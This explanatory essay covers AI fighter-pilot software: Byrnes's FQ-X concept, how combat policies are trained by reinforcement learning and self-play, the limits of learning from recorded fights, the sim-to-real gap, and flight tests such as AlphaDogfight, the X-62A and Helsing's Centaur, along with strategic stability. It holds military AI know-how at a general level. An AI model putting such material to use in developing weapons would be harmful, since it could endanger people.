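# AI fighter pilots, the copying of combat software across a fleet, and stability between armed states

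## The claim that one aircraft's lesson could become every aircraft's skill

Air combat autonomy is the use of software, instead of a pilot, to manoeuvre a military aircraft and direct its weapons against other aircraft. The United States and China are both working on it, in part for uncrewed combat jets. A pilot takes years to become skilled, and that skill is lost when the pilot dies, whereas an air force can copy a program to every aircraft able to run it. If fighting improves the program, a whole fleet could in principle benefit from one aircraft's experience, and the country that owns the fleet might pull ahead of its rivals much faster than pilot training would allow. A sudden lead might tempt that country to attack, or frighten a rival into attacking first.

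### The FQ-X

*Nightfall* (Byrnes, 2014) presented a bold early version of the idea. Michael Byrnes, then a US Air Force captain who taught crews to fly the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, described an imaginary aircraft named FQ-X. It is small, fast and hard to detect. It closes to gun range, uses computer vision to pick out a vulnerable spot on the enemy aircraft, such as the first stage of an engine's compressor, and fires an explosive cannon round into it.

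The enemy pilot has little chance to learn anything from the encounter. FQ-X learns from every detail of it, passes the lesson directly to the aircraft flying with it, and can also send its data to a ground station. If an enemy destroys it, a secure network may still hold the record of its last moments, and the surviving aircraft adapt in near real time to whatever destroyed it. Byrnes wrote that opponents may find that the same tactic "never works twice".

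He contrasted this with the loss of a veteran pilot. An air force that loses a veteran also loses years of training and combat experience, and has to start again with a beginner. Byrnes put the cost of a fighter pilot at about $2.6 million, but the time is harder to replace. According to Aerospace America, a new pilot needs perhaps one to two years to become proficient in fights of four aircraft against four. Human skill also fades without practice, whereas a machine pilot could be stored and returned to service with no loss of skill. When budget cuts grounded 17 American combat squadrons in 2013, readiness suffered for a long time afterwards.

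The Korean War shows how much an air force can lose when experienced pilots go home without passing on what they learned. The Soviet Union rotated whole units instead of individuals. Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* recounts that two elite fighter divisions left together in early 1952, and the two inexperienced divisions that replaced them had to learn without veterans beside them. It cites an estimate by Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson that American F-86 Sabres destroyed 1.4 enemy aircraft for each Sabre lost against the elite divisions, and about 9 for each Sabre lost against all the other Soviet, Chinese and North Korean units flying the same MiG-15.

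Skill explains only part of that gap. Sabre pilots also ambushed MiGs near their airfields, and almost half of the two new divisions' losses between January and August 1952 came during take-off or landing. Still, the gap is large, and an air force that could have copied the departing pilots' skill into the newcomers would have avoided at least part of it.

*Nightfall* claims that a single FQ-X, with a few hundred rounds and enough fuel, could wipe out an entire enemy fleet if its manoeuvring and aim were so good that nearly every round disabled an aircraft. In a note, Byrnes called the gun-aiming system the highest risk to the project. He conceded that if it proved too difficult, designers would have to rebuild the concept around missiles, perhaps at a substantial loss of value. The fleet-killing claim therefore depends on an aiming system that nobody had built. The article's claim about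 shared learning is more durable, because aircraft armed with missiles could share lessons just as well.

Chinese state media later reported something like "never works twice" on a small scale. The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* relayed a 2021 account of an air force pilot, Fang Guoyu, who narrowly beat a simulator program with a carefully prepared tactic. In the next session, the program used the same tactic to beat him. Business Insider's *China says its fighter pilots are battling AI aircraft in simulated dogfights* quotes Fang as saying that a move that wins today "will be in its hands tomorrow". The story comes from official newspapers with an interest in telling it, and it concerns a simulator, where the program presumably had a clean record of everything its opponent did. It is weak evidence about war, but it suggests that more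 than one air force had thought of the idea.

### Byrnes's second thoughts

Eleven years after *Nightfall*, Byrnes, by then a lieutenant colonel with a doctorate, wrote a much more sceptical article with Browne, Harp and another Air Force officer. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, published in summer 2025, states the case for copying about as well as its supporters do. Each robot would be as skilled as every other, software could reproduce new skills without limit, and the long, expensive training of people would shrink to "a copy-and-paste operation". If the Air Force were on a credible path to this, the four officers write, it should commit to it totally.

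They think it is not on that path. They question whether software can make sense of what its sensors pick up and whether anyone can collect enough realistic examples of air combat to train it, and they consider it vulnerable to an adversary who sets out to deceive it. All three objections concern whether there will be a skill worth copying, not copying itself, and copying a poor skill perfectly across a fleet would not make it more useful.

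Byrnes did change his position between *Nightfall* in 2014 and the 2025 article by Browne and colleagues, though he had every reason to defend his original view. In 2014 he warned that treating uncrewed aircraft as mere helpers for crewed fighters might be a tragic underestimate. The 2025 article lists advanced fighters among the things the Air Force should keep buying, and describes the three problems as core limitations of the technology that time and money will not inevitably overcome. Some of the difference is a matter of timing, because *Nightfall* gave no date and allowed that the technology might become viable in one year or in thirty. Browne and colleagues also want research to continue, and would buy early uncrewed aircraft in the small numbers that realistic experiments require.

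In July 2026 DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a modified standard F-16. The programme is meant to test such agents with the same sensors and gaps in knowledge that human pilots have. One of the main complaints in *Ready, Fire, Aim* was that earlier flight tests had given the software perfect information.

### What the software is, and what it has to do

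An air force would copy a combat policy, the learned program that turns what an aircraft senses into manoeuvres and weapon decisions. Many times a second, the policy takes in numbers, such as the aircraft's own speed and height and the distance and bearing of other aircraft, and puts out numbers that move the controls or release a weapon. Its weights, a long list of numbers stored in a file, determine the output for a given input. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that actions that led to good results become more likely. If the policy learns to break left when a missile approaches from the right, that habit is stored in the weights rather than in a rule someone wrote, so copying the file also copies that habit and any bad ones.

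When a traditional uncrewed aircraft loses contact with its pilot, it follows a fixed script of actions that people approved in advance. A system without such a script may do something correct that its operators did not expect, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Much of the appeal of systems that learn is that a surprising tactic may be a good one. But surprises also make it harder to know how the software will behave before it is installed on several hundred aircraft.

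Air combat takes two broad forms. Within visual range, aircraft turn hard against each other and use guns and short-range missiles, and the problem is largely geometry and energy. Beyond visual range, at tens of kilometres or more, crews fight with radar and long-range missiles. They rely on a picture of the fight assembled from sensor data and radio links, which the enemy tries to degrade.

Byrnes deliberately put FQ-X in the close fight, reasoning that a machine that could beat people at the part of air combat pilots regard as an art would probably win the simpler parts too. The DARPA programme suggests a different order of difficulty. Aerospace America reports that its plan begins with dogfighting, moves to single opponents at growing distances, then to pairs, and ends with four against four, so a policy that wins every dogfight may have mastered only the first stage. Brigadier General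 James Valpiani, who ran the programme until that summer, singled out communicating with other aircraft and sharing targets and weapons as things that add complexity.

Byrnes based the prediction that machines would win on the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, an idea of the American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd. A pilot observes the situation, works out what it means, chooses a response and carries it out, then starts again. The side that completes the loop faster leaves the other responding to a situation that has already changed. Byrnes treated each step as information processing, which computers do faster, and concluded that machines would inevitably outfly people.

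The best-known evidence for the loop is weaker than it once seemed. Boyd used the loop to explain why Sabres had supposedly destroyed ten MiG-15s for each Sabre lost in Korea, although the two aircraft were about equal on paper. Robinson, who had once repeated that figure, collects more recent estimates that range from 8.2 to 1 down to between 1.1 and 1.5 to 1. If the true ratio is near the bottom of that range, the loop has little left to explain. Quickness surely helps a pilot, and may help a machine more, but the Korean record no longer shows that it produces lopsided victories.

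### The five links

Copying combat software could lead to one state dominating the air and others fearing it only if five things are true. The policy must learn something useful from a fight, the lesson must copy to other aircraft, the copied skill must decide battles, the resulting lead must outlast the rival's response, and dominance in the air must change what governments dare to do. It is easy to overestimate the chance that all five hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the chance of all five would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 per cent is only an illustration, and a step that holds only partly may shrink the effect without cancelling it.

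Learning from a defeat is harder than recording one, because the data that FQ-X sends home show what the enemy did and how the aircraft was destroyed, but not which response would have worked. Byrnes imagined the aircraft finding that response almost immediately. Fortune (2024) described a less direct method for the X-62A, an experimental American jet that AI software can fly. The software learns in a simulator, engineers test it in flight, and the flight data go back into the simulator. Fang's simulator opponent had an easier task than FQ-X or the X-62A's software, because the man who beat it had just demonstrated a winning move.

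This looks like the safest of the five claims, and it is as far as copying the file goes. In February 2026, Aerospace America reported, an uncrewed jet called Fury ran one company's autonomy program and then another's through the same tests in a single flight. Air Force Reserve Command describes an Air Force team that found a way to use the same software on different military aircraft and update it in less than a day. Neither case involved a lesson from combat, however. Byrnes also noted in *Nightfall* that an autonomous aircraft might switch off its radio links during a fight to avoid detection. If it were destroyed before switching them back on, it would send back no data from the fight, so avoiding detection would at least sometimes mean that the rest of the fleet couldn't learn from it.

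Even if the lesson spreads across the fleet, it may not affect who gains air superiority, which means enough control of the air to operate without prohibitive interference from the enemy. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) places superiority between parity, where neither side has control, and supremacy, where the enemy cannot interfere effectively, and adds that it may hold only in one place or for a limited time. Enemy aircraft are only one of several threats to it. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, Egyptian missile batteries in the Sinai stopped an excellent Israeli air force from doing its job. Better dogfighting would not have helped much against the batteries, and the stalemate ended when Israeli infantry attacked them.

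Byrnes expected an arms race and wrote that rivals might develop a novel countermeasure instead of a matching aircraft. His slogan also applies to the side that is ahead. If its rival has learning software too, the leader's tactics will not work twice either. To stay ahead, the leader would have to keep learning faster than its rival, because any single discovery would soon lose its value.

The last step is political and concerns strategic stability, in which no state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. A sudden military lead can upset this stability if the leading state sees an opportunity that will not last, or if the state falling behind prefers a preventive war, fought now rather than later from a weaker position. A lead could also strengthen stability, since U.S. Air Force doctrine holds that the ability to defeat enemy aircraft and missiles can help deter hostile action.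 Much depends on what the weaker side has left after losing control of the air. If it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack (second-strike capability), attacking it may be nearly as dangerous as before.

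## How a combat policy learns from simulated and recorded fights

A combat policy starts with more or less random weights and flies badly. Engineers improve it mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its weights to earn more. This takes more fights than any air force could stage with real aircraft, so nearly all of them happen in a simulator. Recordings of real fights are used late in the process and are hard to train on.

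### A dogfight as a learning problem

In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues trained simulated F-16s and older, slower A-4 Skyhawks to fight in mixed teams within visual range. They published nearly every number in the design, which makes it easy to follow.

The policy's inputs, called observations, include the aircraft's position, speed and heading, the distance to the nearest enemy, and angles that show which aircraft is pointing at the other. Its outputs, called actions, set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle and fire the cannon. Missiles would make choosing an action harder, because an aircraft carries only a few. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation*, Jung, Son and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated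 F-16 to manage its weapons and defences while manoeuvring. They point out that releasing a weapon also limits which manoeuvres can follow.

The designers use a reward to specify what they want the aircraft to do. An attacking aircraft earns between 1 and 10 points for a kill, with the most for an attack from directly behind. It loses 5 points for being shot down, hitting the ground or leaving the map, and 0.1 points for each shot it fires. It also earns up to 0.05 points per step for being well placed.

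Training searches for the weights that maximise the expected discounted return:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over all the ways the fight might go. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Selmonaj and colleagues set the discount factor γ at 0.995, and each step lasts a hundredth of a second. A reward about 1.4 seconds ahead therefore counts for half its value (0.995¹³⁸ ≈ 0.5), and a 10-point kill ten seconds ahead counts for about 0.07 points. The aircraft gets more than that from two steps in a perfect position. Without the small rewards for position, training would give the policy almost no incentive to start a turn that leads to a kill ten seconds later.

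Those rewards have to be set carefully, because an aircraft that held a perfect position forever would earn 0.05 / (1 − 0.995) = 10 points, the same as for the best possible kill. Killing still earns more in practice, since fights end and enemies shoot back. But a somewhat larger bonus might have produced an aircraft that follows its enemy without ever shooting it down.

After each batch of simulated flying, the training program checks whether each action led to a better or worse result than it had predicted. The difference is the action's advantage, A. If ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, the program adjusts the weights to increase

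ρA − (|A| / 2ε)(ρ − 1)²

with ε set at 0.25. This expression peaks at ρ = 1.25 for an action that went better than predicted, and at ρ = 0.75 for one that went worse. Suppose the policy broke left 10 per cent of the time in some situation and that turned out well. The update then aims for 12.5 per cent. The steps are small because the data come from fights that the old policy flew, and a policy that changed a great deal at once would run into situations that the batch did not cover.

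### Fighting copies of itself

The policy also needs an opponent. *AgilePE* (2026), a paper on drones that chase and evade each other, notes that policies trained against fixed or scripted opponents typically cope poorly with new tactics. In self-play, the policy fights copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

Plain self-play can cycle through the same tactics. A policy may learn tactic B to beat A, then C to beat B, and then return to A because A beats C. A common remedy is to keep past policies and train against all of them, or mostly against those that are hardest to beat.

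Selmonaj and colleagues trained their policy in four stages of increasing difficulty. In the first stage, the opponent flew to random places. In the second, it chased the learning aircraft and fired at it. In the third, the policy fought itself. In the fourth, called league play, the opponent in each new fight used a randomly chosen behaviour from the third stage. The first stage took about 10 hours on a 32-core computer, and later stages took up to 30 hours.

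League play produced stronger policies than self-play. The league-trained F-16 attack policy won 64 per cent of its one-on-one fights against the self-play version and lost 15 per cent. The A-4 policy won 56 per cent and lost 19 per cent. The remaining fights were draws.

In this hierarchical system, each aircraft type has three separate skills (getting behind an enemy, attacking and escaping), and a commander policy picks which one each aircraft should use, choosing again after at most 15 steps. Teams with a trained commander won 90 per cent of three-against-three fights, 87 per cent of five-against-five fights and 83 per cent of ten-against-ten fights. A single network without the hierarchy or the staged training won no fights.

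These win rates measure how much it helps to choose skills well against an enemy that chooses at random. The opposing aircraft had the same trained skills but picked among them randomly, attacking 70 per cent of the time. A human squadron would be a harder test. The single network lacked several parts of the method at once, so its failure is hard to attribute to any one of them.

A similar approach works beyond visual range. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Liu and Gao (2026) simulated fights of two aircraft against two, with four missiles each, in an area of 200 by 100 kilometres. Their policy receives 19 numbers, of which eight describe its own aircraft, six the nearest enemy and five the nearest incoming missile. It chooses among ten commands, such as climbing, turning or launching a missile, and other software flies the manoeuvre.

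Every 20 training fights, the program also makes five slightly altered copies of the policy, tests each in ten fights, and blends the best into the original if it is clearly better. The win rate settled at about 90 per cent after roughly a thousand fights.

Li and colleagues drew opponents from a pool of up to 50 policies, mostly picking ones about as strong as the learner. A version trained against opponents of fixed difficulty also won most of its fights. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning the policy had learned to beat one strategy and little else. So a buyer can't judge which policy is better from the win rate during training alone.

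### What a recording leaves out

If a real aircraft loses to a new enemy tactic but sends home a recording of the fight, engineers can train the policy directly on the recording, or they can rebuild the fight in a simulator and train the policy there.

The simplest kind of direct training is imitation. The training program adjusts the weights until the policy does what the pilot or program in the recording did in each situation. This makes sense if the recorded side won. If it lost, the enemy is the one worth imitating, but the recording contains only what the losing aircraft's sensors detected of the enemy. It may show the enemy's flight path, but not what the enemy saw or the reason for each turn. Small errors also add up, because a slightly wrong turn puts the aircraft somewhere the recorded aircraft never was, where the policy has no example to imitate.

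Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, so the policy can learn to avoid actions that ended badly, but it is harder to learn what to do instead. For example, an aircraft might meet an unfamiliar missile, turn away from it and be destroyed. It could also have dived, or flown at right angles to the enemy radar to make itself harder to track, which is called notching. Here are two invented descriptions of the missile, with the aircraft's chance of survival under each.

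| Response | If the missile is type X | If the missile is type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Turn away (what the aircraft did) | 20% | 20% |
| Notch | 80% | 10% |
| Dive | 10% | 80% |

Turning away fails 80 per cent of the time under both descriptions, so the recorded loss is equally likely under each and gives no reason to prefer either. A thousand recordings of aircraft turning away would establish that failure rate very precisely, but the engineers would still not know whether to notch or dive.

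A program that learns from recorded fights will estimate how well an action would work even if no one tried it in the recordings. If it then picks the action with the highest estimate, it will often pick the one it has overestimated most. Designers of offline methods, which learn only from recordings, usually guard against this by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. A policy trained this way on a recorded defeat will therefore stay close to the actions that lost.

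Old recordings can also mislead because enemies change. Selmonaj and colleagues compared three algorithms, and the one that stores and reuses past experience did worst. They suggest that its stored fights may have been against opponents whose behavior had since changed. But Li and colleagues found that a policy improved faster when they replayed the most valuable old fights more often and corrected for the resulting bias. Reuse can evidently work, at least when a simulator keeps supplying new fights.

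### Rebuilding the fight

If engineers rebuild the fight instead, they first work out from the recording where each aircraft was, what the enemy's missile could evidently do and what rule the enemy pilot seems to have followed. They then create a simulated opponent that behaves the same way, add it to the pool of opponents and retrain the policy, which can now try notching and diving thousands of times. Afterwards they need to test the policy against the old opponents, in case it can no longer beat them.

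How well notching works in the simulator, however, depends on how the engineers model the missile. They have to choose which column of the table to program, and the wrong choice would produce a policy that consistently picks the manoeuvre most likely to get the aircraft destroyed. If they cannot tell which column is right, they could train against both types of missile. Choosing between notching and diving at random would give a 45 per cent chance of survival, more than twice the chance from turning away. Random choice works here only because I made up a table in which one of the untried manoeuvres is good.

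Li and colleagues rate a training opponent's difficulty by how often it beats a fixed, rule-based program. An opponent whose tactics exploit a weakness peculiar to the learned policy might do badly against that program, so training would treat it as easy and perhaps seldom use it. Picking opponents by how often they beat the current policy would be safer.

Fang Guoyu, an experienced pilot who had won an air combat assessment exercise, won a simulated fight with a tactic that his simulator opponent used against him in the next session. The opponent appears to have learned it from a recorded fight. Tate's *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training* traces the story to a report of 12 June 2021 in the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces. Pilots from an unnamed brigade had developed the system with research institutes. Tate infers that the fights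 were mostly at close range, but the newspaper gave no details of them.

The published accounts don't explain how the program did it. It may have imitated Fang's recorded moves, its engineers may have retrained it against a simulated Fang, or it may already have been able to use the tactic. The whole story comes from Chinese state media, and The War Zone notes that it is unclear how widely the air force used the system.

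### Decades of practice in a day

Simulation is attractive mainly because it allows so much practice. Helsing, a German defence company, develops Centaur, an air combat program that has flown a Swedish Gripen fighter. Helsing (2025) said in a press release that self-play reinforcement learning gave Centaur decades of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours.

Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* gives a more specific estimate from Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, that the version in one of the test flights had collected the equivalent of about 50 pilot-years of flying in a few hours. If a pilot-year means 200 hours in the air, that is 10,000 hours. Completing those in five hours would require 2,000 simulated aircraft flying at normal speed, or 200 at ten times normal speed, which is a manageable amount of computing.

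By September 2026, Helsing's technology chief Robert Fink was making a larger claim, of decades of training in minutes or hours, according to dpa-AFX's *KORREKTUR*, a German news agency report. He said the company's simulations no longer depend on real recordings of terrain, weather or enemy aircraft. Users enter the conditions they want, and software generates a matching environment.

All of these figures come from the company that sells the product, though they are plausible. They show how much the program practises, but little about whether that practice resembles a war. Someone still has to enter the conditions for the practice, and can only enter those they have thought of.

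### How many real fights there are

Browne and colleagues argue that simulation cannot make up for the lack of real data. They note that the last two documented American kills of crewed fighters in air combat were in 1999 and 2017. Much of the other military data is classified, unlabelled or out of date. They also don't expect large exercises to supply enough data, partly because instructors there aim to teach people to cope with surprises, rather than show them everything they might meet.

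The 2017 fight illustrates what one recording can contain. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy F-18 that got the US's first air-to-air kill*, US Navy pilot Michael Tremel fired a short-range AIM-9X missile at a Syrian Su-22. The Syrian pilot released flares and the missile missed, so Tremel fired a longer-range AMRAAM, which hit. Engineers would want to know why the first missile missed, but they could not tell from one miss how often flares work.

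The article, which dates from the American war with Iran in 2026, lists no American kill of a crewed aircraft after 2017. In December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reported that another American fighter had probably hit it, and *“Incorrect Targeting” Brought Down the F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz* (D'Urso, 2026) gave friendly fire as the cause. A recording of that shot might help teach a policy to tell friends from enemies, but it would contain no enemy tactics.

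Other countries have fought more. The largest battle took place on 7 May 2025, when some 110 Indian and Pakistani aircraft fought for about an hour. *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025) reports that Pakistan's Chinese-made J-10s shot down at least one French-made Rafale. According to the Indian news site The Wire, a Swiss study lists six shootdowns claimed by Pakistan, five of them by fighters.

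In March 2026 a Qatari F-15 shot down two Iranian Su-24 bombers that were on a low-altitude attack run, according to The Aviationist's *Qatari F-15QAs Confirmed Behind Shootdown of Iranian Su-24s* (2026). Two days later an Israeli F-35 shot down an Iranian Yak-130, a light combat aircraft. Jennings (2026) notes in *Israeli F-35 claims type's first combat kill against manned aircraft* that Israel disclosed no further details.

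In July the top American general told Congress that a Ukrainian F-16 had shot down a Russian fighter for the first time. Military Times' *‘Incredible work’: Ukrainian F-16 downs Russian fighter jet for first time* (2026) adds that some Russian channels credited a ground-based Patriot missile battery instead. The Ukrainian air force says its F-16s had also shot down 2,200 drones and missiles. That is much more experience, but against targets that mostly do not fight back.

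Even if every claim is true, only nine aircraft were lost in those four episodes, and some were bombers or light jets with little chance of winning a duel. The winners' recordings also belong to four different air forces. Friendly air forces may share them. Two Pakistani air force officials told Shah and Patel that China's air chief visited in July 2025 to discuss how Pakistan had used its Chinese equipment against the Rafale. On the whole, though, Browne and colleagues' complaint about scarcity still holds, because even ninety examples would be far too few to train a policy from scratch.

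A combat policy can learn to fight without recordings of real combat, as the policies of Selmonaj and colleagues and of Li and colleagues did. Self-play produces its own data and can arrive at manoeuvres that no person has demonstrated, so it does not fit Browne and colleagues' claim that today's most advanced algorithms can only regurgitate their training data in complex ways. Their claim that a simulation includes only the variables its makers know about is better founded.

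### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in a simulator and in a real aircraft. In Selmonaj and colleagues' simulator, for example, the cannon has an 80 per cent chance at every step of destroying any aircraft inside a narrow cone 3.5 kilometres long. An aircraft that spends two steps, or two hundredths of a second, in the cone has a 96 per cent chance of being destroyed (1 − 0.2² = 0.96). Pilots normally fire real cannon from much closer and often miss. A policy that had learned to rely on the simulated gun would open fire far too early in a real jet.

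Learned programs can be very sensitive to such differences. Browne and colleagues cite a program for detecting breast cancer whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 per cent when it moved to another hospital, where the lighting, the patients and the way staff took the pictures differed. Even within one simulator, Sun's F-16 policy had a mean win rate of only 45.5 per cent when he moved it to four other aircraft without retraining it (*BVR Sim*, 2026).

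In peacetime, an air force can close much of the gap between its simulator and real combat by measuring how its own aircraft turn, how much its sensors lag and how widely its guns scatter their rounds, then correcting the simulator. It cannot do this with an enemy's secret weapons. Indian officials told Shah and Patel, for example, that the Rafale pilots in the battle of May 2025 believed they were out of range because they thought Pakistan's PL-15 missiles reached only about 150 kilometres. Pakistani officials say the missile that hit the Rafale came from about 200 kilometres away, and Indian officials say it came from even farther.

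If Indian engineers had built a simulator that spring, they would presumably have entered 150 kilometres too. The policy would then have learned from self-play that 170 kilometres was a safe distance, and another 50 pilot-years of practice would only have reinforced the mistake.

Engineers can partly guard against wrong estimates by varying uncertain numbers from one simulated fight to the next, a method called domain randomisation. If the enemy missile's range varied between 120 and 220 kilometres, the policy would learn to be careful at 170. It would also miss opportunities against missiles that really did stop at 150. Browne and colleagues object that randomisation still leaves out rare situations and the enemy's ingenuity. That is true of anything engineers don't think to vary, but missile range is an obvious candidate, since 150 kilometres was only the widely cited figure for the export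 version.

The same battle shows why a single real fight can be very valuable to a program that has already had decades of simulated practice. The loss of one Rafale is almost useless as a training example, but it is evidence that the missile's range in the simulator should be 200 km or more instead of 150 km, and that change corrects every future simulated fight in which the missile appears. Real combat may be most valuable for this kind of correction, which takes only a few fights if engineers can agree on what went wrong.

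Explanations of the same air battle may conflict. Pakistani officials say that an electronic attack on India's sensors and communications confused the Rafale pilots, while Indian officials deny that the Rafales were blinded. Pakistan's J-10s could also switch off their own radars and use the picture from a surveillance plane farther back, which made them harder to detect. A policy that learned only to respect a longer missile range would still be vulnerable if the jamming or the silent approach had mattered more. Before training began, the team would have to choose among these explanations or decide to train the policy against all of them.

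General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, said that India quickly "rectified tactics" after its first losses, and within three days, by 10 May, it was striking Pakistani air bases. Cruise missiles carried out some of the strikes, so better flying was only part of the recovery, but India's pilots adapted without needing a new simulator. An air force that took a week to diagnose a defeat and retrain its combat policy would have adapted more slowly than the human pilots the policy had replaced.

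## What learned pilots have done in simulators and in the air

Learned combat policies have beaten experienced fighter pilots in simulators since 2020. In full-size jets they have done about as well as human pilots, judging by two scores from an official and a company with a stake in the work. Flights in 2026 gave the software more realistic information, in one case live data from the aircraft's own sensors, but had easier opponents or none.

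### Five wins in a simulator

DARPA set up the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, the turning and climbing that gets one aircraft behind another at close range. An agent here is a combat policy and the software that runs it. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a simulated arena and practice opponents, and agents from competing teams fought each other there. In August 2020 the winning agent, from the Maryland company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights.

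The agent's five straight wins were probably not luck. If it and the human pilot had been evenly matched, it would have won all five only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). The laboratory concluded in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that AI agents could surpass human experts.

But the pilot had a harder problem. As Browne and colleagues point out, the agent had perfect information about the simulated world, the abilities of both aircraft, and its opponent's position, speed and direction at every moment. The pilot had to work these out from what he could see. A person who loses sight of an enemy for two seconds has to find him again, but the agent never lost track of its opponent. It clearly flew better with perfect information, but the score doesn't show how much of its lead would remain if it had to look for its opponent.

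### The X-62A

Engineers tested such agents in the air on the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. A pilot on board can switch the AI off. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), agents flew the aircraft in 12 tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. DARPA's agents practised dogfighting and AFRL's fought one-on-one beyond visual range, all against computer-generated opponents.

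A simulated opponent gives off no heat and reflects no radar waves, so the jet's sensors cannot detect it and a computer has to tell the agent where it is. These flights could still test whether a policy trained in a simulator would fly a real fighter properly and stay inside its assigned airspace. AFRL reported that the agents did both. It gave no score, and a score against other software would not have meant much.

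In 2023 a learned pilot flew against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes 21 test flights, over which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in just over a second.

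The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. That is good evidence that the agents could fly close to another aircraft without endangering it, but the announcement included no record of wins and losses. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said the program was about more than dogfighting, which the school had chosen as a demanding first problem for testing autonomy in flight.

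The nearest thing to a result is a comment by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who rode in the X-62A in May 2024. He said afterwards that the AI had "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the jet flew at more than 550 miles per hour as it pursued a crewed aircraft.

He was giving his overall impression of tests that his own service ran. Browne and colleagues add that the AI could not dogfight unless the other aircraft sent it an uninterrupted, high-quality stream of information. The AI was only an even match with this help, so it would presumably have done worse without it. But the stream may have helped less than it seems, because a good pilot in clear weather can see much of the same information.

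### Two small drones in China

A Chinese team reported a more one-sided fight with much smaller aircraft. The South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, says military team* describes a paper published in February 2023 by Huang Juntao and colleagues at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, a military institute. An AI pilot flew one small fixed-wing drone, and a person on the ground flew the other by remote control.

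The human moved first, but the AI countered and got behind him. He dived to lure it into the ground, and it positioned itself to wait for him to pull up. He then tried rolling scissors, in which an aircraft suddenly slows and changes course so that its pursuer overshoots, but that also failed. The team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds because he could not get away.

Huang's team emphasized the AI's faster reactions, and also noted that a machine does not fear injury or black out in a sharp turn. Those last two advantages cannot explain the result of this fight, because the human was on the ground. Remote control may instead have been his main handicap, since he could not look around from a cockpit and his commands had to reach the drone by radio.

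The AI made 1,000 decisions a second, using data from sensors on the aircraft or from the ground, so it may not have found the other drone by itself. There was only one fight, and the winner's designers arranged and judged it.

Huang's team said that their next AI pilot could learn during a real flight, with little or no support from the ground, but they described this ability as still under development. That goal is more directly relevant to a fleet that learns from combat. Byrnes's imaginary FQ-X would need the same ability to adapt in near real time.

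### Centaur at long range

How much dogfighting matters depends on how often aircraft fight at close range. Huang's team expected 25 to 40 per cent of future air combat to take place at close range, as stealth and electronic countermeasures improve. Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen, considers combat beyond visual range more critical. In such combat, each side tries to launch a missile from close enough that the other cannot easily escape, then turn away before a missile comes back.

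Helsing's Centaur fought at these distances in a Gripen E over the Baltic Sea. It flew three times in May and June 2025, and on the third flight, on 3 June, it faced a Gripen D with a human crew (Saab, 2025). The Gripen E used its own sensors to track the other jet, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Each side also had an airborne early-warning aircraft, which watched the fight from farther away with a large radar. The testers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and in some runs cut off the data from command and control.

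Centaur steered the jet and told the pilot when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to fire, and the missiles were simulated. Sprenger of Defense News reported that company executives said Centaur also avoided flight paths that could have led to trouble in a closer fight.

In *AI on wings*, a set of slides from that October, Peter Nilsson (2025), Saab's head of advanced programmes, answered the question "Who won?" with "50/50…in May". He did not say how many fights this covered. If Centaur won five of ten, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. Saab's own account also puts the flight against the Gripen D in June, not May. Nilsson may have been speaking loosely, or counting fights in a simulator.

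If the score does refer to the flights, it is more impressive than Kendall's even fight, because Centaur did not need its opponent to report its own position. Saab and Helsing had also started the project less than six months earlier. On the next line of his slide, Nilsson asked how Centaur would do "today", after another 150 years of simulated training. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot, had predicted in June that some pilots would still have a chance against such an opponent, but that this would change fast.

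Wandt may well be right about mock combat, but the claim is less certain for war because a computer decided which missiles in these fights would have hit. A wrong estimate of an enemy missile's range would distort the flight test as much as the training.

### The perception objection

Browne and colleagues published a criticism of the American tests the same summer, arguing that the tests left out the hardest part of air combat, which is working out what is going on. A pilot's displays may label friendly aircraft as enemies or the reverse, show aircraft that do not exist, and omit real ones. The enemy also adds to this confusion on purpose.

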